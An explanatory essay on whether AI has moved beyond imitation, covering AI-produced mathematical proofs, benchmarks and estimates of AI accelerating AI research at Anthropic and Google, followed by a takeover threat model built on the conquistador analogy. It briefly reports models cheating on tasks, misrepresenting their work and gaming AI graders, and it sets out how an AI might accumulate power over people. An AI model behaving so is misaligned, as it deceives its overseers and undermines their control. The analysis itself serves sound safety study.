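The argument's starting point is also weaker than it looks, because an imitator can outperform everyone it imitates. Edwin Zhang and colleagues showed this in 2024 with a chess model trained only on games by players rated below 1,000. When it consistently chose the moves to which it assigned the highest probability, it played at about 1,500. Weak players make different mistakes, so the most popular move is often better than a typical player's move. For example, if three players each find the right move 70% of the time and err independently, a majority vote finds it 78% of the time. But voting doesn't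 correct a mistake that nearly everyone makes.

Predicting a text can also be harder than writing it, as Yudkowsky pointed out in 2023. A scientist writes down the result of an experiment after running it, but a model in training has to predict the result before seeing it. Training therefore rewards an ability that the scientist didn't need, though the model may not acquire it.

The essay's postscript made an exception for mathematics and perhaps coding, where a machine can check answers quickly and reliably. It suggested that models could produce good training data for themselves in these fields, and that AI mathematicians with an IQ of 1,000 might arrive long before AI scientists of the same standard. Three years later, this looks like the essay's best prediction.

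### A cultural technology or a normal one

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued in *Science* in 2025 that large models are better understood as cultural and social technologies, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, than as intelligent agents. All of these technologies help people use information that other people have gathered. A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know, and a large model condenses an enormous amount of text that anyone can draw on by asking questions.

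Gopnik, a psychologist who studies how children learn, found some support for this view in an experiment with Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy. They asked which object would help someone draw a circle without a compass: a ruler, a teapot with a round base or a stove. Most texts associate rulers with compasses, but only the teapot works. Children usually chose the teapot, and several language models of the time chose it less often. The children could think about what the objects would do, while the models seemed to rely more on which words go together.

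The comparison with markets can also be used against this case, because a market can arrive at a price that nobody knew before trading began. A cultural technology can therefore produce knowledge as well as pass it on. Evans himself was one of the three writers who predicted in 2026 that people and AI agents would together bring about the next intelligence explosion.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, compared AI with electricity in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, because organisations change slowly and regulators will insist on caution where mistakes are dangerous.

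They also doubted that AI would far surpass people at most real tasks, since people can use AI and other tools too. They accepted that computers far surpassed humans at chess, but thought few real-world tasks were like that. Mathematics now looks like one of those few, because AI has solved problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. This doesn't refute their argument about how AI spreads, because mathematicians can accept a proof without reorganising an institution or changing a law.

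### An operator with no invariant subspace

When a globe turns, the points on its axis stay still and the points on its equator move within the same plane. The axis and the plane are *invariant subspaces* because the rotation doesn't carry any point out of them. Every linear transformation of a complex vector space with finite dimension above one has an invariant subspace larger than a single point and smaller than the whole space.

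Mathematicians asked whether this still holds in a Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional space that has lengths and angles, for transformations that can't stretch anything by more than a fixed factor. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) gives the history. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read found transformations without invariant subspaces in Banach spaces, a more general kind of space that may lack angles, but the Hilbert case stayed open. In 2013 Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof that an invariant subspace always exists, then withdrew it when others found a gap. Enflo published his own argument for the same answer in 2023.

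The answer turned out to be no. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic published a five-page proof, written by an internal version of its model Claude, that constructs a transformation with no such subspace. The proof starts from transformations of finite-dimensional spaces that reduce everything to zero when repeated enough times. Claude fitted these into larger and larger blocks and took the limit.

Claude had earlier work to draw on. On 5 November, while working on the problem, it read a construction from an OpenAI result of the previous month, and it had its proof nine days later. The OpenAI result dealt with an easier question about *hyperinvariant* subspaces. A subspace is hyperinvariant if the transformation maps it into itself and so does every other transformation that commutes with the first, meaning that the two give the same result in either order.

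The OpenAI construction could not have solved the harder problem without changes, because it separated the blocks with projections that commute with the transformation. If a projection *P* commutes with a transformation *T*, then T(Px) = P(Tx) for every *x*, so *T* maps the range of *P* into itself. The range is therefore an invariant subspace, which a counterexample must not have. Claude instead linked copies of the same block through small perturbations.

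The proof combines a month-old construction with a new way of joining its parts. Small perturbations are a standard tool in this field, but a literature search would not have found the answer, because nobody had used them to join these parts. The construction also came from another AI company, so Claude was no longer drawing only on what mathematicians had published in journals.

Anthropic also supplied a version for Lean, a program that accepts a theorem only if every step follows from earlier ones. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an independent rebuild that passed three different proof checkers. The auditors also confirmed that the formal statement concerns Hilbert spaces, and that the proof fails, as it should, without a condition the theorem needs. The mathematician Cătălin Badea wrote a step-by-step explanation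 for human readers. *Le « Mozart des maths » a tenté une expérience* (Lausson, 2026) reports that Terence Tao, who won the Fields Medal in 2006, spent more than an hour going through the proof on video. Tao accepted it, though he remained wary of verification by computer.

### The permanent and the determinant

The determinant of a square table of numbers is calculated from products that each contain one number from every row and every column. Half of the products are added and half are subtracted. The *permanent* is the sum of the same products. For a table with rows 1, 2 and 3, 4, the determinant is 1 × 4 − 2 × 3 = −2, and the permanent is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10.

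A table with 20 rows and 20 columns has about 2.4 billion billion such products. The minus signs allow a shortcut that gives the determinant in a few thousand multiplications, but nobody has found a comparable shortcut for the permanent. In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that none exists, a claim known as VP ≠ VNP. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that many specialists saw it as a step towards resolving P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve.

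Anthropic released a proof by Claude on 23 November 2026, and OpenAI released its own a few hours later. Anthropic's proof shows that for a table with *n* rows, the number of additions and multiplications must grow at least as fast as

2^(c(log n)^(4/3))

for some positive constant *c*. A polynomial such as n^k equals 2^(k log n) if the logarithm is to base 2. However large *k* is, c(log n)^(4/3) eventually overtakes k log n, so no polynomial is large enough.

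Some of the techniques were very old. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that Anthropic's proof uses a variant of a theory by Volker Strassen to split the problem into two cases. A rank argument settles one, and diagonalization settles the other. Georg Cantor used diagonalization in the nineteenth century to show that no list can contain every real number, by building a number that differs from each entry in at least one digit. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls diagonalization "the oldest trick in the book", but he also describes a "highly nontrivial" step in both proofs that compresses the problem before diagonalization can work.

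Neither proof follows the best-known human plan, geometric complexity theory. For about 25 years, researchers in that programme had tried to separate the permanent from the determinant with tools from algebraic geometry. Fortnow notes that Anthropic's proof uses essentially no algebraic geometry. In *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, 张 (2026) reports that Tom Gur of Cambridge thinks the result goes far beyond the techniques mathematicians had before. Varun Kanade of Oxford added that P versus NP itself would need new methods.

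Fortnow agrees with Kanade. The proof works for additions and multiplications, and Fortnow sees no way to extend it to everything an ordinary computer can do. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he tells readers not to expect AI to settle P versus NP soon. Aaronson thinks no one knows whether a proof will come in a week or a year. If Fortnow and Kanade are right that existing tools can't settle the problem, an AI proof would be stronger evidence of invention than any result so far.

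### How much was new

Other results from 2026 range from those that used human methods to those whose ideas seem to have come almost entirely from AI. OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe flowing liquids and gases. RTVE's *El "juego de ecuaciones" que acercó a matemáticos españoles* (2026) reports that OpenAI later acknowledged the contribution of Spanish mathematicians who had told reporters that the method was theirs. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *El problema de Navier-Stokes, resuelto* (2026) names them as Diego Córdoba, who had worked on the problem for years, and his former student Luis Martínez Zoroa.

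The result closest to Swanson's work concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of them do. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had raised this to 67.2% by combining recent results from two groups with a paper that Enrico Bombieri published in 2000. Claude also added something of its own. Anthropic singles out Claude's decision to treat the zeros on and off the line together, calling it a matter of "courage". In November the company proved a more general form of the hypothesis, which raised the figure to 100%.

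An algorithm for minimum spanning trees is at the other end of the range. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points in a network. Computer scientists had wanted an algorithm that was guaranteed to find one in time proportional to the size of the network, without relying on chance. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted such an algorithm in November. In a passage that Aaronson quotes, they credit the main ideas entirely to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They checked and simplified what it produced.

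AI has also contradicted expert opinion. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve a standard type of logic puzzle grows exponentially with the puzzle's size. Aaronson had put the chance that P differs from NP at 97%, and the refutation lowered his estimate to 95%. A system that only repeated what experts believed would not have produced that result.

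None of this requires a model to become more intelligent while it works. Developers normally freeze a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, before people use it. A frozen model can still read a paper, try an approach and switch to another if that fails, because each step stays in the text it is working with. Finding a proof doesn't make it better at mathematics, apart from giving it one more theorem to use. This is applied intelligence, and it can achieve much more than the imitation argument suggests.

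The claim that recombining existing knowledge eventually stops producing new results also fails in mathematics, because there are infinitely many theorems and each one proved can be used to prove others. Progress may still slow as the remaining problems get harder, but it won't stop for lack of new observations.

### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI can learn something it could not have looked up. It comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded. Each environment is a small game without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting and watching what happens. The score depends on how efficiently the player does this compared with people, so a model that wins only after a lot of aimless wandering gets little credit.

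When the foundation released the test in March 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* reported that people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored below 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% with the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). His *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) gives ARC Prize's figures for GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models.

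In March, these scores strongly supported the view that models depend on stored knowledge. By November, they were good evidence against the strictest form of that view, because a model that could only retrieve what it had read could not play the games. But developers may have trained the newer models on many similar games, in which case the test games are less unfamiliar than they look. The software around the model also contributed to Astra's perfect score, since the same model scored almost 30 points lower without it.

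The rise does not show that any model improved its own ability to learn. Developers replaced the March models with new ones, and a model with frozen weights retains nothing from a game after the session ends unless its notes are saved. The test also includes only games that people can solve. A perfect score therefore shows that a model can learn a small new world about as efficiently as people do, but not how well it would learn one that people find difficult.

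### Data that no human wrote

Much of the progress beyond imitation comes from reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts to prove a theorem in Lean, and Lean accepts ten of them. The developer then adjusts the weights so that the reasoning in those ten becomes more likely. If this raises the success rate on similar problems from one in 1,000 to one in 50, the next 10,000 attempts yield about 200 proofs, and the model can move on to problems that were previously too hard. The model writes all of these proofs itself, just as AlphaGo Zero played its practice games against itself.

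In a closed domain like mathematics, Lean lets a model go beyond its human training data without experiments, although it adds no facts about the outside world.

Reinforcement learning has nothing to reward if all 10,000 attempts fail, so the model must already succeed sometimes. That initial ability comes mostly from human text, and some researchers suspect that the training only brings it out more reliably. Yang Yue and colleagues tested this in 2025 by comparing models before and after such training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem. With hundreds of attempts, the original models solved more problems, so training had mostly made rare successes more common. But Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer that year, and it solved some problems that the original model failed on every attempt. Both experiments used much weaker models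 than those of late 2026, whose proofs are hard to explain if such training only brings out existing ability.

The same method becomes extremely slow where only an experiment can check the answer. Suppose training takes a million graded attempts. If a proof takes ten seconds to check, a thousand computers can grade them all in under three hours. The Albany trial of fish oil lasted 17 weeks and had 32 patients. A thousand hospitals, each running one such trial at a time, would need more than 300 years and 32 million patients to grade a million treatments.

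A more capable model would need fewer attempts, and robots could speed up many laboratory experiments. Developers can also replace the experiment with a simulation, but a simulated patient is only as accurate as its programmers' understanding of real patients. They can also have a second AI grade the answers, though the model may then learn to give answers that score well but are wrong.

Finished experiments are a better source of rewards. A developer can hide the outcome of an old trial, ask a model to predict it and reward correct predictions. A model trained this way might learn to predict which new treatments are worth testing, so that doctors waste fewer years on the others. But the supply of old trials is limited, and people still have to run the new ones.

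## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

A model with frozen weights can prove a famous theorem without getting any better at research, so such a proof does not show whether AI is speeding up its own development. Finding out requires measuring how fast a laboratory's models are improving and how much of that pace is due to AI. Several organisations tried to do this in 2026, and their estimates ranged from no significant speed-up at Google DeepMind to roughly a doubling at Anthropic.

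### What would count as sustained acceleration

Suppose a laboratory gives its researchers an AI assistant and the pace of progress doubles. If the assistant never improves, the pace will fall again as ideas get harder to find. If each new model helps more than the last, the pace may stay doubled or keep rising. These cases look identical for the first few months, so a single doubling does not show sustained recursion. A speedup that grows with each model generation, after accounting for added computing power and staff, would be better evidence.

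Cunningham and colleagues make the same allowance in their definition. They call acceleration self-sustaining when AI systems can speed up progress without any growth in staff, training compute or other outside inputs.

This matters because the outside inputs grow very fast. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that staff numbers at leading laboratories have grown two- to threefold a year and the supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold. To combine inputs like these, they weight the growth rate of each by its share of spending. If a third of the money goes on staff, who multiply by 2.5 each year, and the rest on chips, total research effort grows by a factor of

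2.5^(1/3) × 3.3^(2/3) ≈ 3.0

a year, before AI has helped with anything. A laboratory that began to spend even faster than this could speed up with no recursion at all.

### How much of the work AI does

Companies can most easily count the share of work that AI does. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report several such figures in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*. At Anthropic, AI wrote a few percent of the approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI reports using AI assistance in practically all parts of the company. Google reports using AI, to varying degrees, in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas.

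None of these figures is a speed. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI speeds up 80% of the work tenfold and the rest not at all. The 80 days shrink to 8, but the other 20 days remain, so the project takes 28 days and goes about 3.6 times as fast. In general, if AI speeds up a share *f* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

| Share of work that AI speeds up | Speed-up on that share | Speed-up of the whole project |
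|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 times | 3.6 times |
| 80% | 20 times | 4.2 times |
| 80% | 100 times | 4.8 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 5.3 times |
| 95% | 10 times | 6.9 times |

This project combines the two processes. Better models keep speeding up the AI's part, while people do their part at a constant pace. If each new model only did the same 80% of the work faster, the project's overall speedup would level off just below a factor of five. Raising the AI's share from 80% to 90%, with no gain in speed on any task, speeds up the project more than going from ten times to a hundred times as fast on the original 80%.

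Writing code is only part of research, so Anthropic's 80% figure for code doesn't belong in this formula. If coding took up 40% of a researcher's time and AI made it instantaneous, research would go 1.7 times as fast.

Anthropic's post on recursive self-improvement, *When AI builds itself*, also reported how much code the company's staff were producing. Thomas Kwa of METR asked what a rise in code output implies about research. If coding is half of a researcher's job and the other half must keep pace with it, even instant coding could only double the code that person produces. A much larger rise means that the other work was not a strict bottleneck, or that people are producing code they would not previously have bothered to write. One reader gave an example of the second case, in which a team tests more product ideas than before but finds good ones about as often. Kwa notes that others at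 METR disagree with his modelling assumptions.

Companies have also asked their staff how much faster they work with AI. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. People may also count time saved on tasks they would never have done by hand.

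### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough measurement so far avoids most of these problems by studying the models instead of the staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the method. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

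The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they have risen since.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | about 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR) |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
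| AECI, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

On the main estimate, Anthropic made about two years of progress at the old rate in one year. The figure falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

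Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, once newer internal models are included, the data no longer fit a single jump at the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model with an otherwise unchanged pace. Someone who saw only the public models could still argue for that reading. A single jump would be a one-off gain, which might come from nothing more than a larger training run. Including the internal models also raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

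Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, with other factors playing a larger part in late 2025.

METR is a credible source, but outsiders can't check the reasoning behind that guess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure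 how to put it together.

The published comparison also covers only two periods. It shows that progress sped up after October 2025, but METR would need a third period faster than the second to show that the speed-up is growing. The size of the speed-up depends on the scale, as with chess ratings. Most of the tasks behind the scores have clear answers, the kind on which self-improvement loops already work best.

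### How much faster the researchers must be

Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

1. Models improve through better software and through more training compute. If each used to contribute half of the progress and only software sped up, software must now advance three times as fast for the total to double, since 1 + 1 has become 3 + 1. Cotra thinks 2.5 to 3 times is reasonable, and uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.
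2. Better software takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments stays on its old path, software progress rises with the square root of labour. The researchers' labour must therefore go 2² to 3² times as far, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster. After several months of this, the necessary figure might be about 10.

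Anthropic staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times. Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside the company, and warns against picturing each researcher as a team of ten, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

Step 3 also affects how to interpret a steady result. Suppose METR measured Anthropic again in a year and found it still progressing at twice the old pace. If ideas are getting harder to find at twice the old rate, and the number of human researchers grows no faster than before, AI's contribution must have grown all year to maintain that pace. The steady pace would then reflect a feedback loop just strong enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, rather than a one-off gain.

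All this assumes that the computing power for experiments did not grow faster too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it probably did. If AI lets researchers think of more ideas and write the code to test them, a company has a strong incentive to buy more chips to run the tests. He uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

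Tripling both labour and computing power triples progress, whereas tripling labour alone would have raised it by a factor of only 1.8. When Tadepalli accounts for extra research compute, AI's share of the acceleration at Anthropic drops from 80% to less than half.

The chips that train a new model and the chips that test ideas for it are separate inputs, so METR's confidence about training compute doesn't settle this. Tadepalli's objection doesn't make the speed-up less real either. If the extra chips are worth buying because of AI's help, and sales of better AI pay for them, the chips are also part of a loop, which Cunningham and colleagues call an economic feedback loop. This loop is slower than one in software because it requires manufacturing chips. It also fails the strict test of holding the outside inputs fixed, so an acceleration that relied on it would weaken if the supply of chips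 did.

### Thresholds at Anthropic, steady progress at Google

By Cotra's summary, Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. It is met when the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI automating the research is plausibly the cause.

In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which METR had read. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", though it thought the estimate more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from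 automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

In early November, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thought the company had already crossed it. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy allows this, since expecting the acceleration is enough to meet the threshold. But the announcement is therefore a forecast, made by people with excellent information, and is weaker evidence that the loop already exists than the word "met" suggests.

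By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found that AI has not significantly accelerated Google DeepMind's research process from end to end, although it is automating some components while people remain involved. The news site Decrypt reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. It also reported that Google's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

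The following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said in an interview reported by The News International that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. He used the term to mean AI helping to build its successors.

The two statements conflict less than they seem to. AI could contribute a great deal at Google without raising the pace of progress if ideas were getting harder to find at the same time, just as faster computers did not shorten design cycles at Intel. The situation may also have changed, or the executive may have used a grander phrase with a reporter than the safety team would have. In any case, AI can write most of a company's code while capability climbs at the same rate as before, which is a good reason to distrust the share of code written by AI as a measure of acceleration.

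### Choosing which experiments to run

Judgement about which experiments are worth running seemed to be the hardest part of research to automate. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this judgement in *TasteVal* (October 2026) with eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model under test designed the experiments and drew conclusions from the results, but the same separate coding agent always carried out the experiments, so skill at writing code could not make up for poor choices.

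Jaffe and Sherburn scored how efficiently each participant used computing power for experiments, and recruited 24 experts for comparison. They compared Claude Opus 5.5 with the best expert attempt on each task, which is a much harder standard than the average. The model was 2.3 times as efficient, meaning it needed about 43% of the computing power to get equally far.

If a shortage of chips for experiments would otherwise slow the loop, this skill would ease that shortage's effect. A laboratory that got 2.3 times as much from each experiment would be in much the same position as one with 2.3 times as many chips. It would gain less if its own staff were better than the recruits, or if its real decisions were unlike the eight tasks. One decision that may well differ is which large training run to risk hundreds of millions of dollars on.

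Efficiency on the test has doubled about every three months since December 2025. That is a factor of eight in nine months, so on this trend the best model of December 2025 was about 0.3 times as efficient as the best experts. At this rate, efficiency would increase 16-fold in a year.

The trend is good evidence that AI research judgement is improving quickly and does not stop at the level of human experts, but by itself it is not evidence of recursion. Transistor counts also doubled at a steady rate for decades, although the engineers who designed the chips did not become more intelligent. If recursion were getting stronger, the doubling time should shrink, and nine months is too short a period to tell whether it is shrinking. The test also measures how good each model is but not why it improved, so a company could produce the same trend by spending more on each new model.

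### What researchers expected, and what the evidence now supports

In August and September 2025, before most of these measurements existed, Field, Douglas and Krueger asked AI researchers what they thought would happen. They invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each. They published the results in March 2026 as *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*.

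| Where the researchers worked | Number |
|---|---|
| A leading AI company | 7 |
| Formerly at a leading AI company | 4 |
| Universities | 9 |
| Elsewhere in industry | 3 |
| Nonprofits | 2 |

Twenty of the 25 people named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, in which models become very good first at coding and then at AI research. They disagreed about what would happen after that, with academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies.

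The interviewees are not a representative sample of AI researchers. Seven came from searches for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight from related conference workshops, and ten from personal contacts and recommendations. People who dismiss the subject had little reason to accept an interview. Field and colleagues also read out a fairly undemanding definition, which required AI to build better AI with "exponential growth in AI capabilities" and eventually no human help. Someone could agree that this is possible and still doubt that growth would be faster than exponential.

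A year later, in September 2026, Chan and colleagues weighed the evidence again. The 22 authors include Jack Clark of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They note that the best AI systems in 2023 could complete AI research tasks that took an expert seconds, and that the best systems now complete tasks that take hours or days. Some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI will be able to do months-long projects by mid-2028. One automated system has written a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading conference.

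Chan and colleagues also report that models still disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced people can solve, though it may take them days.

They judge that AI's help had not yet reached the level needed to set off an explosion but was probably approaching it, which fits the rough estimate by Cunningham and colleagues. They take existing estimates of returns to suggest that diminishing returns would not prevent an explosion, and they find the evidence on computing power mixed. They have hardly any data on how much the hardest tasks to automate would slow progress, or on how far a laboratory could get around training runs that last three months or more.

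Their argument that the effects could be large does not depend on any of these estimates. If a leading company had a tenth as many researchers, or if its researchers worked a tenth as fast, progress would surely slow dramatically, so it would be odd if a far larger workforce made no difference. They calculate that once AI matched expert researchers at today's running costs, one company's chips could run the equivalent of millions of them. The argument is persuasive that more researchers would speed up progress, but less persuasive about how much, because a company that lost nine-tenths of its staff would lose people it relied on, while the millionth extra researcher might have nothing useful to do.

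Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report the missing numbers, including the share of research contributions that come from AI, the pace of gains in algorithmic efficiency, and how spending is split between people, experiments and AI labour. Outsiders could use those figures from several successive model generations to subtract the effect of growth in chips and staff and see whether the remaining acceleration was rising. Without them, the public may learn of a change late. Of the 20 interviewees who gave Field and colleagues a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected companies to release them publicly.

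## Whether catastrophe requires recursion

The public might learn of an intelligence explosion too late to do much about it. But AI could also endanger people without an explosion. Arguments about the danger often run three claims together:

- AI will become vastly more intelligent than people.
- It will do so suddenly.
- It will gain decisive power over people.

Recursive self-improvement would make a large and sudden gain in intelligence more likely, but the catastrophe people fear is a loss of power, which need not involve such a gain. People have often lost power to others who were no more intelligent than they were. A superhuman mathematician that could only print proofs would have little power, even if it appeared overnight. AI could also become vastly more intelligent over a century, which would leave people time to adapt.

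According to *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, classic analyses of the risk depend heavily on assuming that AI could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. Without that advantage, an AI faces a harder decision, because an attempt might fail and make people more wary.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

An AI that started out in a laboratory would have little money and no army. Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at AI Impacts, thinks that three conquests of the early sixteenth century count against the idea that such an AI would need godlike intelligence or technology to become stronger than the rest of the world combined.

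Kokotajlo (2020) begins with Hernán Cortés, who landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, over 200,000 of them in its island capital, Tenochtitlan. Cortés won over peoples who resented Aztec rule, entered the capital as a guest and took the emperor hostage. His expedition was illegal, so a Spanish governor sent a force twice as large to arrest him. Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors. The capital then rebelled, and in the summer of 1520 the Spaniards fought their way out at night with heavy losses. Cortés came back the following May with a huge allied army, and the city fell in August.

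Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He approached the emperor with promises of peace, ambushed his retinue and gave orders through him for months before killing him. The Inca resisted for decades and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but Spain controlled the region by 1572.

Afonso de Albuquerque wanted ports instead of an empire, and in 1506 he helped the king of Portugal plan to seize the harbours that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and some of his enemies had more cannons than he did.

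| Battle | Date | Attackers | Defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goa, second attack (Afonso) | November 1510 | 1,680 Portuguese | 8,000–10,000 |
| Malacca (Afonso) | August 1511 | 1,500 Portuguese, 800 auxiliaries | 20,000 |
| Aden (Afonso, defeated) | March 1513 | 1,700 Portuguese, 800 auxiliaries | unknown |
| Tenochtitlan (Cortés) | May–August 1521 | about 1,000 Spaniards, 80,000–200,000 allies | 80,000–300,000 |

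Better technology helped, but Kokotajlo doubts that it was enough. He thinks 500 local warriors with all of Cortés's equipment, and the training to use it, would not have conquered Mexico. He credits the difference to strategy and diplomacy, which the invaders had learned from earlier conquests. He later tested this view by writing down predictions and checking them against a long nineteenth-century history. As he reports in *Predictions/questions about conquistadors*, Pizarro had interviewed Cortés before setting out, while the Incas knew nothing of what had happened to the Aztecs. They let Pizarro through their defences, walked unarmed into his ambush, and kept obeying their emperor while Pizarro held him captive.

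The Spaniards' advantage over the Incas was an example of applied intelligence. They were no cleverer than the Incas, but they drew on knowledge the Incas lacked and, unlike the time traveller in the year 1200, had brought the equipment to use it.

The conquests also contained a feedback loop. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes a takeover as a process of persuading people to obey you, in which each victory brings allies for the next battle. Cortés's army grew from about 500 to at least 81,000 in 25 months, a little over seven doublings. He was reinvesting power while his intelligence stayed the same, although a plot of his army's size that left out the disaster of 1520 might have looked like FOOM.

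### Disease, allies and failures

Matthew Barnett, a reader of Kokotajlo's post, objected that disease was the main reason the conquests succeeded. Smallpox reached the Incas before Pizarro did. It killed an emperor and his heir, which set off a civil war, and by some estimates 60% to 90% of the population within a few years. Kokotajlo replied that an empire that outnumbered the invaders 10,000 to one would still outnumber them 1,000 to one after losing nine-tenths of its people. Barnett thought such an empire would lose far more than nine-tenths of its strength, because its chain of command would collapse.

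The history Kokotajlo read gives some support to his view of Mexico. Cortés had ruled through the captive emperor for several months before smallpox arrived, and the disease killed many of Cortés's allies too, including a ruler of Tlaxcala who had helped arrange the alliance. Kokotajlo concluded that Cortés would have had a better than 10% chance of winning without smallpox. Peru fits Barnett's account better, although civil wars often happen without an epidemic. Disease played no part in Afonso's victories, but he took far less territory.

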